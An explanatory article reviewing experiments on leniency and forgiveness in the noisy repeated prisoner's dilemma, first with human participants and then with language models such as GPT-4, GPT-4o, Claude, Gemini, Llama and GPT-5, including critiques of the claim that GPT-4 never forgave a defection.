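The 384 participants played anonymously at computers. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Defecting gave both players nothing. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average, and when a game ended, everyone moved on to a new partner. Participants played about 8 to 12 games on average, depending on the treatment. The researchers arranged the pairs so that nobody's behaviour could affect a partner they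 would meet later. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and the average participant left with $22.

In the main treatments, Fudenberg and colleagues had the computer reverse each chosen action with probability 1/8. At the benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, they also tried error rates of 1/16 and zero. They told participants the error rate in the instructions and warned them that they would never learn what the other person had chosen. The instructions called the two options A and B, not cooperation and defection.

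With errors, constant defection is the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5, but cooperation can also be an equilibrium at the higher ratios. The table covers the last four games of each session, when participants had some practice. "First defections excused" is how often a player who had always cooperated kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. "Returns to cooperation" is how often a player who had retaliated cooperated in the next round. The last three columns show estimated shares of participants. The lenient and forgiving groups overlap, and both include unconditional cooperators.

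| Ratio, error rate | Cooperation | First defections excused | Returns to cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 18% | 31% | 29% |
| 2, 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 62% | 29% | 17% |
| 2.5, 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 60% | 44% | 14% |
| 4, 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% | 57% | 23% |
| 4, 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 82% | 78% | 5% |
| 4, none | 78% | 42% | 19% | 40% | 53% | 7% |

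(The paper's text gives 17 percent for excused defections at a ratio of 1.5, but its own table and a later paper by the same researchers give 29.)

Errors made people more lenient. At the ratio of 4, participants excused 42 percent of first defections when there were no errors, 77 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent at 1/8. The researchers did not expect leniency to be higher at the lower error rate and could not explain it. The estimated strategies show a sharper contrast between games with and without errors. In the error-free games, more than half of the lenient group consists of unconditional cooperators, who are hard to tell from conditional ones when partners rarely defect. Without them, the lenient share is 16 percent without errors and 57 percent at an error rate of 1/8.

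At a ratio of 2, most participants were lenient enough to excuse a first defection, but few forgave by returning to cooperation once they had retaliated. About 46 percent used lenient grim trigger, defecting permanently only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2 more than doubled the share of first defections that people excused, but returns to cooperation became common only at 2.5.

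Participants also excused more defections than accidents can account for. At the ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, 76 percent chose to cooperate in the first round, so by Bayes' rule only about 31 percent of the defections in that round were accidents. Accidents make up a larger share of defections after several rounds of cooperation.

In written comments that Fudenberg and colleagues collected after the games, participants explained their reasoning. One treated a single defection as an error and two in a row as proof that the partner was "a selfish jerk". Another mostly cooperated but included a few defections, "hoping they would appear accidental". A third tried to end alternating retaliation by cooperating even after the partner had defected.

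### Inferring strategies from choices

Because strategies can't be observed directly, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the shares in the table using a maximum-likelihood method introduced by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The method assumes that each participant follows one strategy from a list of candidates throughout, apart from occasional mistakes in choosing an action. These mistakes are separate from the computer's reversals. The researchers could see what participants chose before any reversal, so they used those choices in the estimation.

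Suppose Ana plays six rounds against Ben and all actions go as planned. The table shows what each strategy would have prescribed for her.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's action | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Ana's choice | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | D | D |
| Tit for two tats | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| Lenient grim trigger (two rounds) | C | C | C | C | C | D |
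| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |

If β is the chance of a mistake, a strategy that matches m of her choices and misses n of them gives her play a likelihood of

(1 − β)^m β^n.

At β = 0.09, about the estimate for the ratio of 4, tit for two tats has a likelihood of 0.91⁶, or 57 percent. Tit for tat mispredicts two choices, so its likelihood is 0.91⁴ × 0.09², or 0.6 percent. Always defect mispredicts five, which practically rules it out.

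The method does not assign Ana to a single strategy. It looks for the population shares p(s) and the mistake rate that together make everyone's choices most likely, by maximising

Σᵢ ln[Σₛ p(s)Lᵢ(s)],

where Lᵢ(s) is the likelihood of participant i's choices under strategy s. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the estimate on 100 random resamples of the participants. They also tried the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and it recovered the shares reasonably well.

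Ana's six rounds also show a weakness of the method, because lenient grim trigger fits them exactly as well as tit for two tats. The two strategies would differ only in round 7, when tit for two tats would return to cooperation after Ben's cooperation in round 6 and lenient grim trigger would keep defecting. Games of eight rounds offer few chances to make such distinctions, so the researchers did not try to separate permanent retaliation from retaliation that lasts more than two rounds. Some of their grim-trigger players may therefore have been willing to forgive eventually.

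With four games per person, the method can also miss strategies that fewer than 5 percent of people use, and it can find only strategies on the list. The main list of 20 had no strategies that involve chance, and simulations showed that the method would misclassify a generous tit-for-tat player as someone who waits for three defections in a row before retaliating. When Fudenberg and colleagues added generous tit for tat at nine levels of generosity, these versions accounted for 10 to 19 percent of participants at the ratios of 2 and above. Lenient strategies with longer memories still accounted for 43 to 57 percent. Win-stay, lose-shift was on the main list, but its estimated share was zero at all four ratios with an error rate of 1/8, even at the ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium.

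### Which strategies earned most

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how many points per game each strategy would earn against the estimated mix of participants. The table compares the best strategy that people used with tit for tat and constant defection, at an error rate of 1/8.

| Ratio | Best strategy in use | Its points | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always defect | 3.73 | 2.40 | 3.73 |
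| 2 | Lenient grim trigger (two rounds) | 9.03 | 8.71 | 8.53 |
| 2.5 | Two defections after two in a row | 14.72 | 14.64 | 11.33 |
| 4 | Tit for two tats | 29.67 | 29.01 | 21.04 |

At the three higher ratios, lenient strategies earned the most, but tit for tat earned only 0.5 to 4 percent less. Games of eight rounds are too short for retaliation echoes to lower earnings much. At the ratio of 4, constant defection earned 29 percent less than tit for two tats, yet 23 percent of participants used it.

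Defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy would have raised a player's earnings further, by about 5 percent at a ratio of 2 and by less than 1 percent at the higher ratios. The estimates suggest that almost nobody did this. Tit for two tats therefore did well against the participants, although it is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments.

Lenient grim trigger, by contrast, can be an equilibrium because of the errors. At the ratio of 4, it is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3 and 28 percent. Without errors, a player could defect once without punishment, since the rule ignores an isolated defection. When errors are frequent, defecting once is risky because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good.

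The researchers concluded that leniency was mostly strategic. Kindness does not seem to explain it, because when participants could give money to a stranger after the games, those who gave more had been no more likely to excuse a defection.

### Showing what the partner intended

If people are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from deliberate defections, they should become less lenient once they can. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by showing participants both the action their partner intended and the one that occurred. They kept the earlier experiment's error rate of 1/8 and continuation probability of 7/8, and used benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 4. They recruited 128 new participants, some of whom played without errors as a comparison group, and took the other comparison groups from the earlier experiment.

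Showing participants what their partners meant to do raised cooperation from 32 to 60 percent at the ratio of 1.5 and from 59 to 75 percent at the ratio of 4. The corresponding rates without errors were 49 and 78 percent, so errors no longer noticeably reduced cooperation once intentions were visible. When a partner's intended and actual actions differed, 82 percent of participants' next choices matched the intention.

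Some participants also took the outcome into account, in ways that depended on the payoffs. At the ratio of 1.5, an estimated 15 percent used a strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner. At the ratio of 4, about 19 percent excused an intended defection if it had accidentally turned into cooperation.

Participants also needed less memory. At the ratio of 4, the share of cooperative strategies that looked back at most one round rose from 43 to 81 percent. This supports the idea that when intentions are hidden, people look further back to work out what their partner intended.

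Uncertainty about intentions explains only part of the leniency, though. At the ratio of 4, people excused 66 percent of first defections when intentions were hidden and 55 percent when they could see that the partner had meant to defect. At the ratio of 1.5, the figures were nearly the same, at 29 and 28 percent. Many people at the higher ratio were evidently willing to give a second chance to a partner who had defected on purpose.

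Leniency can also change how the partner behaves, but this is hard to isolate when two participants influence each other. In 2002, Paul Van Lange and colleagues controlled one side of the game. According to Rand and colleagues, participants could choose how much to cooperate with a partner they believed was a person. The partner was actually a computer that played either tit for tat or a more lenient rule. Errors lowered participants' cooperation with the partner playing tit for tat, and a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

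### Letting players explain themselves

People outside a laboratory seldom see each other's intentions, but they can say what they intended. Arechar and colleagues ran an experiment with 312 participants at the University of Nottingham, again with a continuation probability of 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8. Half of the participants had to send a message with each action, either "I chose A" or "I chose B". The partner saw the message and the action that occurred. If Ana defected and her message claimed cooperation, Ben knew that either an error had changed her action or she had lied.

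When a player defected and claimed it was an accident, she was usually lying. Accidents accounted for only 24 percent of such cases at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and 8 percent at a ratio of 1.5. Players admitted about 60 percent of their deliberate defections, but the ones they lied about still greatly outnumbered the accidents.

The messages still influenced people, mainly when the partner had a good record. At the ratio of 2, people cooperated 52 percent of the time with a partner who had cooperated, then defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate. They cooperated 29 percent of the time with a partner who had cooperated, then defected and admitted it. The 52 percent figure fell to 16 percent if the partner had also defected and made the same claim a round earlier.

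At the ratio of 2, messages raised overall cooperation from 33 to 44 percent. At 1.5, cooperation fell from 25 to 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in first-round cooperation, from 39 to 28 percent, was only marginally significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that messages help when payoffs are favourable than that they hurt otherwise.

Which participants earned more also depended on the ratio. At the ratio of 1.5, those who usually opened by defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.43 points per round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. At the ratio of 2, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the others.

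### When each player sees a different signal

The experiments described so far used implementation errors, so both players always saw the same actions. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) studied perception errors. A 2015 version of the paper describes three treatments, all with a continuation probability of 0.9. In the first, players saw each other's actions correctly. In the other two, each action produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, so each knew what the other had seen. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the partner. Payoffs depended on a player's own action and the signal about the partner, so they did not reveal the partner's true action. Expected payoffs were the same in all three treatments.

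People cooperated about as often under private monitoring as in the other two treatments, although theory suggests this is difficult because it requires finely tuned random play. Partners chose the same action much more often than if they had chosen independently, though slightly less often than in the other treatments. The most common cooperative strategies were not lenient when players saw actions correctly, but all of them were lenient when signals could be wrong. People were less forgiving with private signals than with public ones.

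The effect of sharing signals may depend on the payoffs. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares the same three kinds of monitoring at several payoff levels. Public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was low.

People also respond to how accurate their signals are. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) estimated that a significant proportion of participants under private monitoring followed generous tit for tat. Participants retaliated more when signals were more accurate, whereas the equilibria of generous tit for tat require them to retaliate less. They were harsher than the theory predicts when signals were accurate and milder when signals were inaccurate. This makes sense if people treat a signal as evidence of what the partner did.

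Cartels have often used more than private signals. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members worked hard to share their sales figures with each other.

### Knowing about errors and learning from experience

Participants at Harvard and Nottingham knew the exact error rate before they started. Few people know this in ordinary life, and these experiments did not test what happens when they don't. A 2002 experiment by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder, which Aoyagi and colleagues summarise, suggests that such information matters. The experimenters occasionally altered the payoffs in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and participants cooperated less when nobody told them afterwards that this had happened.

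The way an error is described can also matter. Rand and colleagues gave each of 96 online participants one of two explanations of the same random mechanism. One described a chosen action that sometimes fails, and the other described options with uncertain results, as in a lottery. People who read the first explanation rated a bad result after a cooperative choice as less intentional (2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7) than people who read the lottery explanation did (3.3).

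Experience had a limited effect on behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues found that participants in games with an error rate of 1/8 opened with cooperation 72 percent of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65 percent if not. But first-round cooperation rose significantly over the session only at the ratio of 2. Arechar and colleagues found no significant trend in any treatment at Nottingham. Rand and colleagues found that first-round cooperation rose when participants could see intentions and when there were no errors, but not when errors hid the intentions. People who cannot tell why a partner defected have more trouble learning which strategy works best.

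People who almost always defect learn the least because they seldom find out how a partner responds to cooperation. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, 16 percent of Fudenberg and colleagues' participants defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make these participants more likely to try cooperating in the next game.

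The number of defectors also varies between groups of participants. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the Harvard experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues as part of a project on the reliability of experimental economics. A public database of replications lists the replication as successful because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Arechar and colleagues add that Camerer's group recruited participants at the California Institute of Technology, kept the original game lengths, and obtained nearly the same results.

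Their own participants at Nottingham were much less cooperative. Without messages, at the ratio of 2, they cooperated 33 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent at Harvard. The estimated share of constant defectors was 37 percent at Nottingham and 17 percent at Harvard, and at the ratio of 1.5 it was 44 and 29 percent. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from the participants themselves or from the different sequence of game lengths.

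These estimates use the Harvard list of 11 strategies. With a shorter list of four, Arechar and colleagues estimated from the same choices that 63 percent of participants always defected at the ratio of 1.5 and 44 percent at the ratio of 2. On the shorter list, constant defection also covered strategies such as defecting first and then playing tit for tat, which the longer list counts separately.

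## The report that GPT-4 never forgave a defection

An early and often repeated finding about language models is that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner had defected once. Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported it in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). They had posted a first version under the same title in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The experiment

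Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this at the start. The prompt gave the payoffs in plain sentences and called the two options F and J, so that words like "cooperate" could not steer the answer. It also listed both players' choices and points in every earlier round. This list was the model's only record of the game.

The model had to answer with a single token, the unit in which language models produce text, so it could not reason in writing first. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0. At that setting, the model gives its most probable answer.

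Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 10, and the other got nothing. GPT-4 played against itself, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Akata and colleagues left out several smaller open models because these picked whichever option came first more than 95 percent of the time.

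The models also played against three scripted opponents. One always cooperated and one always defected. The third defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds, whatever the other player did. The researchers added it to see whether a model would start cooperating again.

GPT-4 did not forgive the script's single defection. It cooperated in round 1 and scored 0 because the script defected, then defected in each of the next nine rounds, although the script cooperated in all of them. GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the script with 10. The older text-davinci-003 was more forgiving and earned less, scoring 74 after defecting only once against the same script, at some point after round 1.

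### Changes to the prompt

To check whether the wording of the prompt caused GPT-4's reluctance to forgive, Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, used other letters, and replaced points with dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and outcomes described in words. They concluded that no particular feature of the prompt explained the reluctance.

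Their results mostly support this. In nearly all combinations of letters and currencies, both players cooperated in at most 10 percent of rounds, although 90 percent was possible. But two of the versions that paid in coins were exceptions, so the wording had at least some influence.

GPT-4 may not have understood that its partner would go on cooperating, so the researchers told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, including the first.

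In another version, they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The idea came from the Harvard experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which people excused more first defections when actions could go wrong. With this addition, GPT-4 defected in round 2 but cooperated again from round 3, so it became forgiving but not lenient in the terms used here.

The table shows what each course of play earns against the script that defects once.

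| GPT-4's play | Version of the prompt | GPT-4's points | Script's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then always defects | Standard | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Always defects | Told the partner's plan | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Defects only in round 2 | Told that the partner can make mistakes | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Always cooperates | Not observed | 72 | 82 | 154 |

Forgiving lowered GPT-4's score by 16 points and raised its partner's by 64. GPT-4's own score under its standard behaviour was close to the maximum of 95, so that behaviour can be called a failure only if the goal is a high joint score.

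### Human partners

For the published version, 195 people recruited online played GPT-4 in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. The researchers told participants that they might face a person or an artificial agent, but everyone faced GPT-4, either in its basic form or with a prompt that made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

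In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction step slightly increased joint cooperation but did not detectably change people's scores. Across both games, it made participants more likely to believe they had played with another person.

This experiment provides little evidence about forgiveness. Akata and colleagues did not use the prompt about mistakes when GPT-4 played people, because asking for predictions had changed its behaviour more reliably. The main comparisons also cover average scores and joint cooperation over whole games, not how often GPT-4 resumed cooperating after a person had defected and then cooperated.

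### Was it a grudge?

If forgiveness only means cooperating again after retaliating, GPT-4 clearly did not forgive the script. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), another study of language models in this game, calls a player forgiving if it cooperates again after the opponent has sought forgiveness. Nine cooperative moves in a row would surely count as seeking forgiveness. The disagreement is over why GPT-4 kept defecting, which matters for predicting how it would act with other partners.

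One explanation is that defection earned more points. Against a partner who will cooperate whatever happens, defecting earns 10 points a round and cooperating earns 8, so a player with no interest in punishment would also defect. By round 5 the script had twice answered a defection with cooperation, which was good evidence that it would never retaliate. The announced last round strengthens this explanation, because backward induction then leads to defection from the start. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection can be the optimal choice when the number of rounds is known, especially against a partner who is sure to cooperate.

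The version in which GPT-4 knew the partner's plan fits this explanation well. GPT-4 always defected, which is the best possible reply to that plan, and it did so from round 1, before the partner had done anything to retaliate against.

GPT-4's other games are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of it as "particularly unforgiving and selfish". Against the script that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80, although constant defection would have earned 100. It may not have known that this partner would always cooperate. But in round 10 it could have gained 2 points at no risk, since the partner could no longer retaliate, and it still cooperated. It did the same against Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and itself. The researchers also report that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when they varied the probability that the game would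 continue, so it was not working backward from a known end.

Across the scripted games, GPT-4 kept cooperating after mutual cooperation and defected after each of the other three outcomes, which points to a fixed rule. In the notation for memory-one strategies, this rule is (1, 0, 0, 0), the approximate version of grim trigger. The game against the script that defects once could not have shown this alone, because win-stay, lose-shift would have produced the same ten moves. The game against constant defection distinguishes the two strategies, because win-stay, lose-shift would have returned to cooperation every other round, whereas GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times.

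Even this rule has an exception in the published data, where GPT-4 defected in 7 of 10 rounds against Claude 2 and scored 43 points. If these figures describe a single game, as the round percentages suggest, the payoffs allow only one combination: one round of mutual cooperation, two in which GPT-4 cooperated alone, and seven of mutual defection. In that case, GPT-4 must have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected. We can't tell from the totals whether it ignored the first defection or retaliated before cooperating again. Either way, "never forgave" is accurate only for its play against the script.

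Simple repetition could also account for much of the pattern. From round 3 on, the prompt included GPT-4's own earlier defections, and a model trained to continue text may tend to give the same letter again. In the coordination game, GPT-4 likewise kept choosing its preferred option while a scripted partner alternated, although it could predict the alternation correctly when asked. Akata and colleagues similarly attribute its lack of planning to a focus on the immediate context. Repetition cannot fully explain the pattern, however, because one sentence about mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 switch back to cooperating in round 3.

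A partner that retaliates would have distinguished these explanations better. Suppose the script had defected in round 1 and then played tit for tat. GPT-4 would have earned 50 points by defecting in every later round, 66 by returning to cooperation in round 3, and 72 by ignoring the first defection. A player who cared only about points would have had a reason to forgive. If GPT-4 had kept defecting anyway, exploitation could not have explained it.

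### A game without errors

The scripted opponent defected because it was programmed to. Players' actions always matched their choices, and neither player misread the other. Even in the version whose prompt mentioned mistakes, none occurred and the opponent played exactly as before, whereas the Harvard experiment had real errors.

The prompt result therefore shows that GPT-4's behaviour was easy to change, but not why it changed. GPT-4 may have judged that the defection was probably an accident, or it may equally have taken the remark as a hint that the user wanted it to be forgiving. Varying the stated error rate would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a player who weighs the evidence should excuse fewer defections when accidents are rare.

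The script also made recovery unusually easy. It never retaliated, so no retaliation echo could start, and a single cooperative move by GPT-4 would have restored mutual cooperation at once. The ten rounds, with only one scripted defection, didn't test how GPT-4 would handle retaliation, an accidental defection of its own, or a second or third defection by its partner.

Temperature 0 limits the evidence in another way. With the same prompt, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so playing the game again yields close to the same ten moves. The nine defections are not independent observations either, because each became part of the prompt for the next. The robustness checks help considerably because they add different prompts. But the method records only the most probable letter, so GPT-4 would have looked equally unforgiving whether its probability of defecting was 51 percent or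 99 percent.

The finding is solid within these limits. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately in a short game of known length, one opening defection by the scripted player ended its cooperation under almost every prompt wording the researchers tried. Adding a sentence about mistakes to the prompt restored cooperation. Neither result shows how often GPT-4 would have recovered from real errors.

### How others have repeated the finding

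In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) gave a later version of GPT-4 two personas, one told to care about fairness and the other to be selfish, and ran 100 five-round games for each pairing. The model wrote out its reasoning before each choice and ran at temperature 1, so its answers could vary. After a round of mutual defection, the fair persona cooperated 6 percent of the time and the selfish one 9 percent. Guo said this difficulty in restoring cooperation was consistent with what Akata and colleagues had found.

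However, the script that defects once never produced mutual defection in the standard version. From round 3 on, GPT-4 was always responding to a round in which it had defected and its partner had cooperated. After such rounds, Guo's fair persona returned to cooperation 75 percent of the time and the selfish persona 10 percent. This closer comparison suggests that GPT-4 could be quite forgiving or hardly forgiving at all, depending on the persona in its prompt.

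Press coverage presented the behaviour as a weakness. In AIwire (2025), the senior author, Eric Schulz, said the AI sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good", and that it retaliated instantly but struggled to see the bigger picture of trust and compromise. That is a reasonable description of the joint result, which was 100 points out of a possible 154, but it omits the paper's own point that constant defection was the equilibrium of this game.

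Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, raise a more general objection to experiments of this kind. A finished game shows only the situations that arose in it, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a different opponent. For each possible outcome of the previous round, they instead asked each model 50 times what it would do next. The later GPT-4o gave the answers of grim trigger, although the prompt mentioned only "several rounds" and no fixed end. This pattern can therefore appear without an announced last round, at least in a closely related model.

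## How later language models respond to defection

Language models differ widely in how they respond to defection, and even one model can behave differently from one experiment to the next. *Nicer Than Humans* reported an early example, in which three models each played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. However, these opponents did not react to the models' moves, so forgiveness could not restore cooperation and constant defection earned the most. Llama 3's harshness was therefore also the profitable choice, as GPT-4's had been against the script that defected once.

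Later studies give the probability that a model cooperates after each outcome of the previous round, which allows a closer comparison. P(C|CD) measures how often a player lets a defection pass. P(C|DC) comes closer to forgiveness in the strict sense, because it covers a player who has retaliated while the partner went back to cooperating. (It also covers defections that the player started.)

### Seven tournaments

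For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tournament had five phases, and entrants that scored well usually got more copies in the next phase. Six of the tournaments had 24 players each, and in these an OpenAI model and a Google model faced ten fixed strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and a player that chose at random. The seventh had 20 players, and in it GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku faced each other, a random player and a program that used Bayes' rule to guess its opponent's strategy.

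After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The prompt gave the model this probability, a list of up to 20 past moves and an instruction to maximise its total score. The model wrote a short explanation before each move.

The table shows how often the newer models cooperated after each outcome, where each outcome lists the model's own action first. In the "random player returning" tournament, the researchers put a random player back into the field in every phase.

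| Tournament | Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| 25% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| 75% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 16.7% | – | – |
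| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10%, random player returning | GPT-4o mini | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| 10%, mostly language models | GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

(The paper's text gives 16.5 percent for GPT-4o mini in the first tournament, but its table gives 15.5.)

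Gemini let 3.4 percent of defections pass when matches lasted about ten rounds on average, and 1.7 percent when they lasted about four. This fits theory, since a player gains less from restoring cooperation when little time is left. GPT-4o mini did not become stricter as matches got shorter, but its figure for the shortest matches is weak evidence because it rests on only six occasions, and the model retaliated on five of them. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving by either measure. Even Gemini returned to cooperation after a fifth of its successful defections in the first tournament, which GPT-4 never did against the script.

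These percentages depend heavily on the opponents. With the same prompt and the same 10 percent chance of each round being the last, GPT-4o mini let defections pass three times as often against other language models as against fixed strategies. Both models also let more defections pass when the random player kept returning. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisy environment, but the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they could not have known that the opponents had changed. A simpler explanation is the different mix of opponents, because P(C|CD) counts a defection after eight friendly rounds the same as one by a player who has defected throughout, and the proportions of the two vary with the mix. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

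One match shows how a model can misjudge which player defected first. Before its fourth move against generous tit for tat, Gemini noted that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, concluded that it would probably defect again, and defected. Generous tit for tat never defects first, so both of its defections must have been responses to Gemini's defections.

### Asking for the strategy itself

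Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of changing opponents by asking for a model's next move after each possible outcome of a single previous round. The models had to answer with one letter and no explanation, and the payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It gives the average number of rounds two copies would need to return to mutual cooperation after one defected by accident, if they made no further errors and always chose with these probabilities.

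| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger | Never |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | 3.2 |
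| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit for tat | 3.9 |

Four of the five models retaliated every time. By P(C|CD) alone, they were as strict as GPT-4 and stricter than the people in the Harvard experiment, who excused 42 percent of first defections in games without errors. But the models differed in what they did after retaliating. If the partner had cooperated in the meantime, Claude Sonnet 4 always returned to cooperation and GPT-4o never did.

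The models often retaliated even when this could not earn them more points in the next round. In one version of the game, a player received 10 points if the partner cooperated and nothing if the partner defected, whatever the player did. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o still answered every defection with a defection, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 48 of 50 trials, and GPT-5 in 46. Llama was the only model that never retaliated.

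The recovery times show that a rule that looks forgiving can still fail to restore cooperation after an accident. Suppose Ana and Ben both follow Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and Ana defects by mistake. Ben retaliates in the next round while Ana cooperates. Ana then retaliates while Ben returns to cooperation, and they keep alternating like two tit-for-tat players. Forgiver did well in Zagorsky and colleagues' game, but players in that game move in turns, while here both move at once.

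Another error by either player normally ends the alternation, because Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection. At an error rate of 5 percent, two Forgiver players would recover in about 12 rounds, compared with 31 for tit for tat, and would cooperate 72.5 percent of the time in the long run.

GPT-5's answers lead to faster recovery because it is less likely to cooperate after its own defection. After a slip, Ben retaliates and Ana defects again with probability 0.46. If she does, both cooperate in the next round, so recovery takes 1/0.46 + 1, or about 3.2 rounds on average. Two copies of GPT-4o would go straight to permanent mutual defection.

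Pal and colleagues also let the models play each other, but no accident happened in those games. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, all 15 pairings cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. GPT-4o therefore looked as cooperative as Claude Sonnet 4, although their answers to the separate questions were nearly opposite.

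### Small changes to the question

Adding a single sentence to the prompt often changed a model's strategy. When the prompt gave even a 1 percent chance that the game would end after each round, Llama switched from something like generous tit for tat to grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's answers stayed the same at every stopping probability up to 50 percent. GPT-5 adjusted more sensibly, returning to cooperation after a successful defection in 86 percent of trials at a stopping probability of 1 percent, 78 percent at 20 percent and 18 percent at 50 percent. None of the five models left any defection unpunished once the prompt stated a stopping probability.

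Instructions about goals had larger effects. The table shows the number of trials, out of 50, in which each model cooperated right after its partner exploited it.

| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Maximise your own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Think about fair outcomes | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
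| Maximise your points, but consider the other's welfare | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulate points, but do not exploit | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| Be a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Under the last four instructions, all five models cooperated after mutual defection in every trial. GPT-4o had never done so without these instructions. When instructed to maximise its own points, Claude Sonnet 4 always defected, even in the first round.

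When Llama was shown only the last round, it cooperated after a defection in 13 of 50 trials, compared with 38 when it was also shown that the round before had been mutual cooperation. It never cooperated if the partner had exploited it in both rounds, which resembles tit for two tats. Unlike tit for two tats, it always cooperated if the earlier round had been mutual defection.

GPT-5 cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when its partner defected after GPT-5 had defected, so it usually accepted retaliation it had provoked, as a contrite player would. It always retaliated when the partner defected after a cooperative round.

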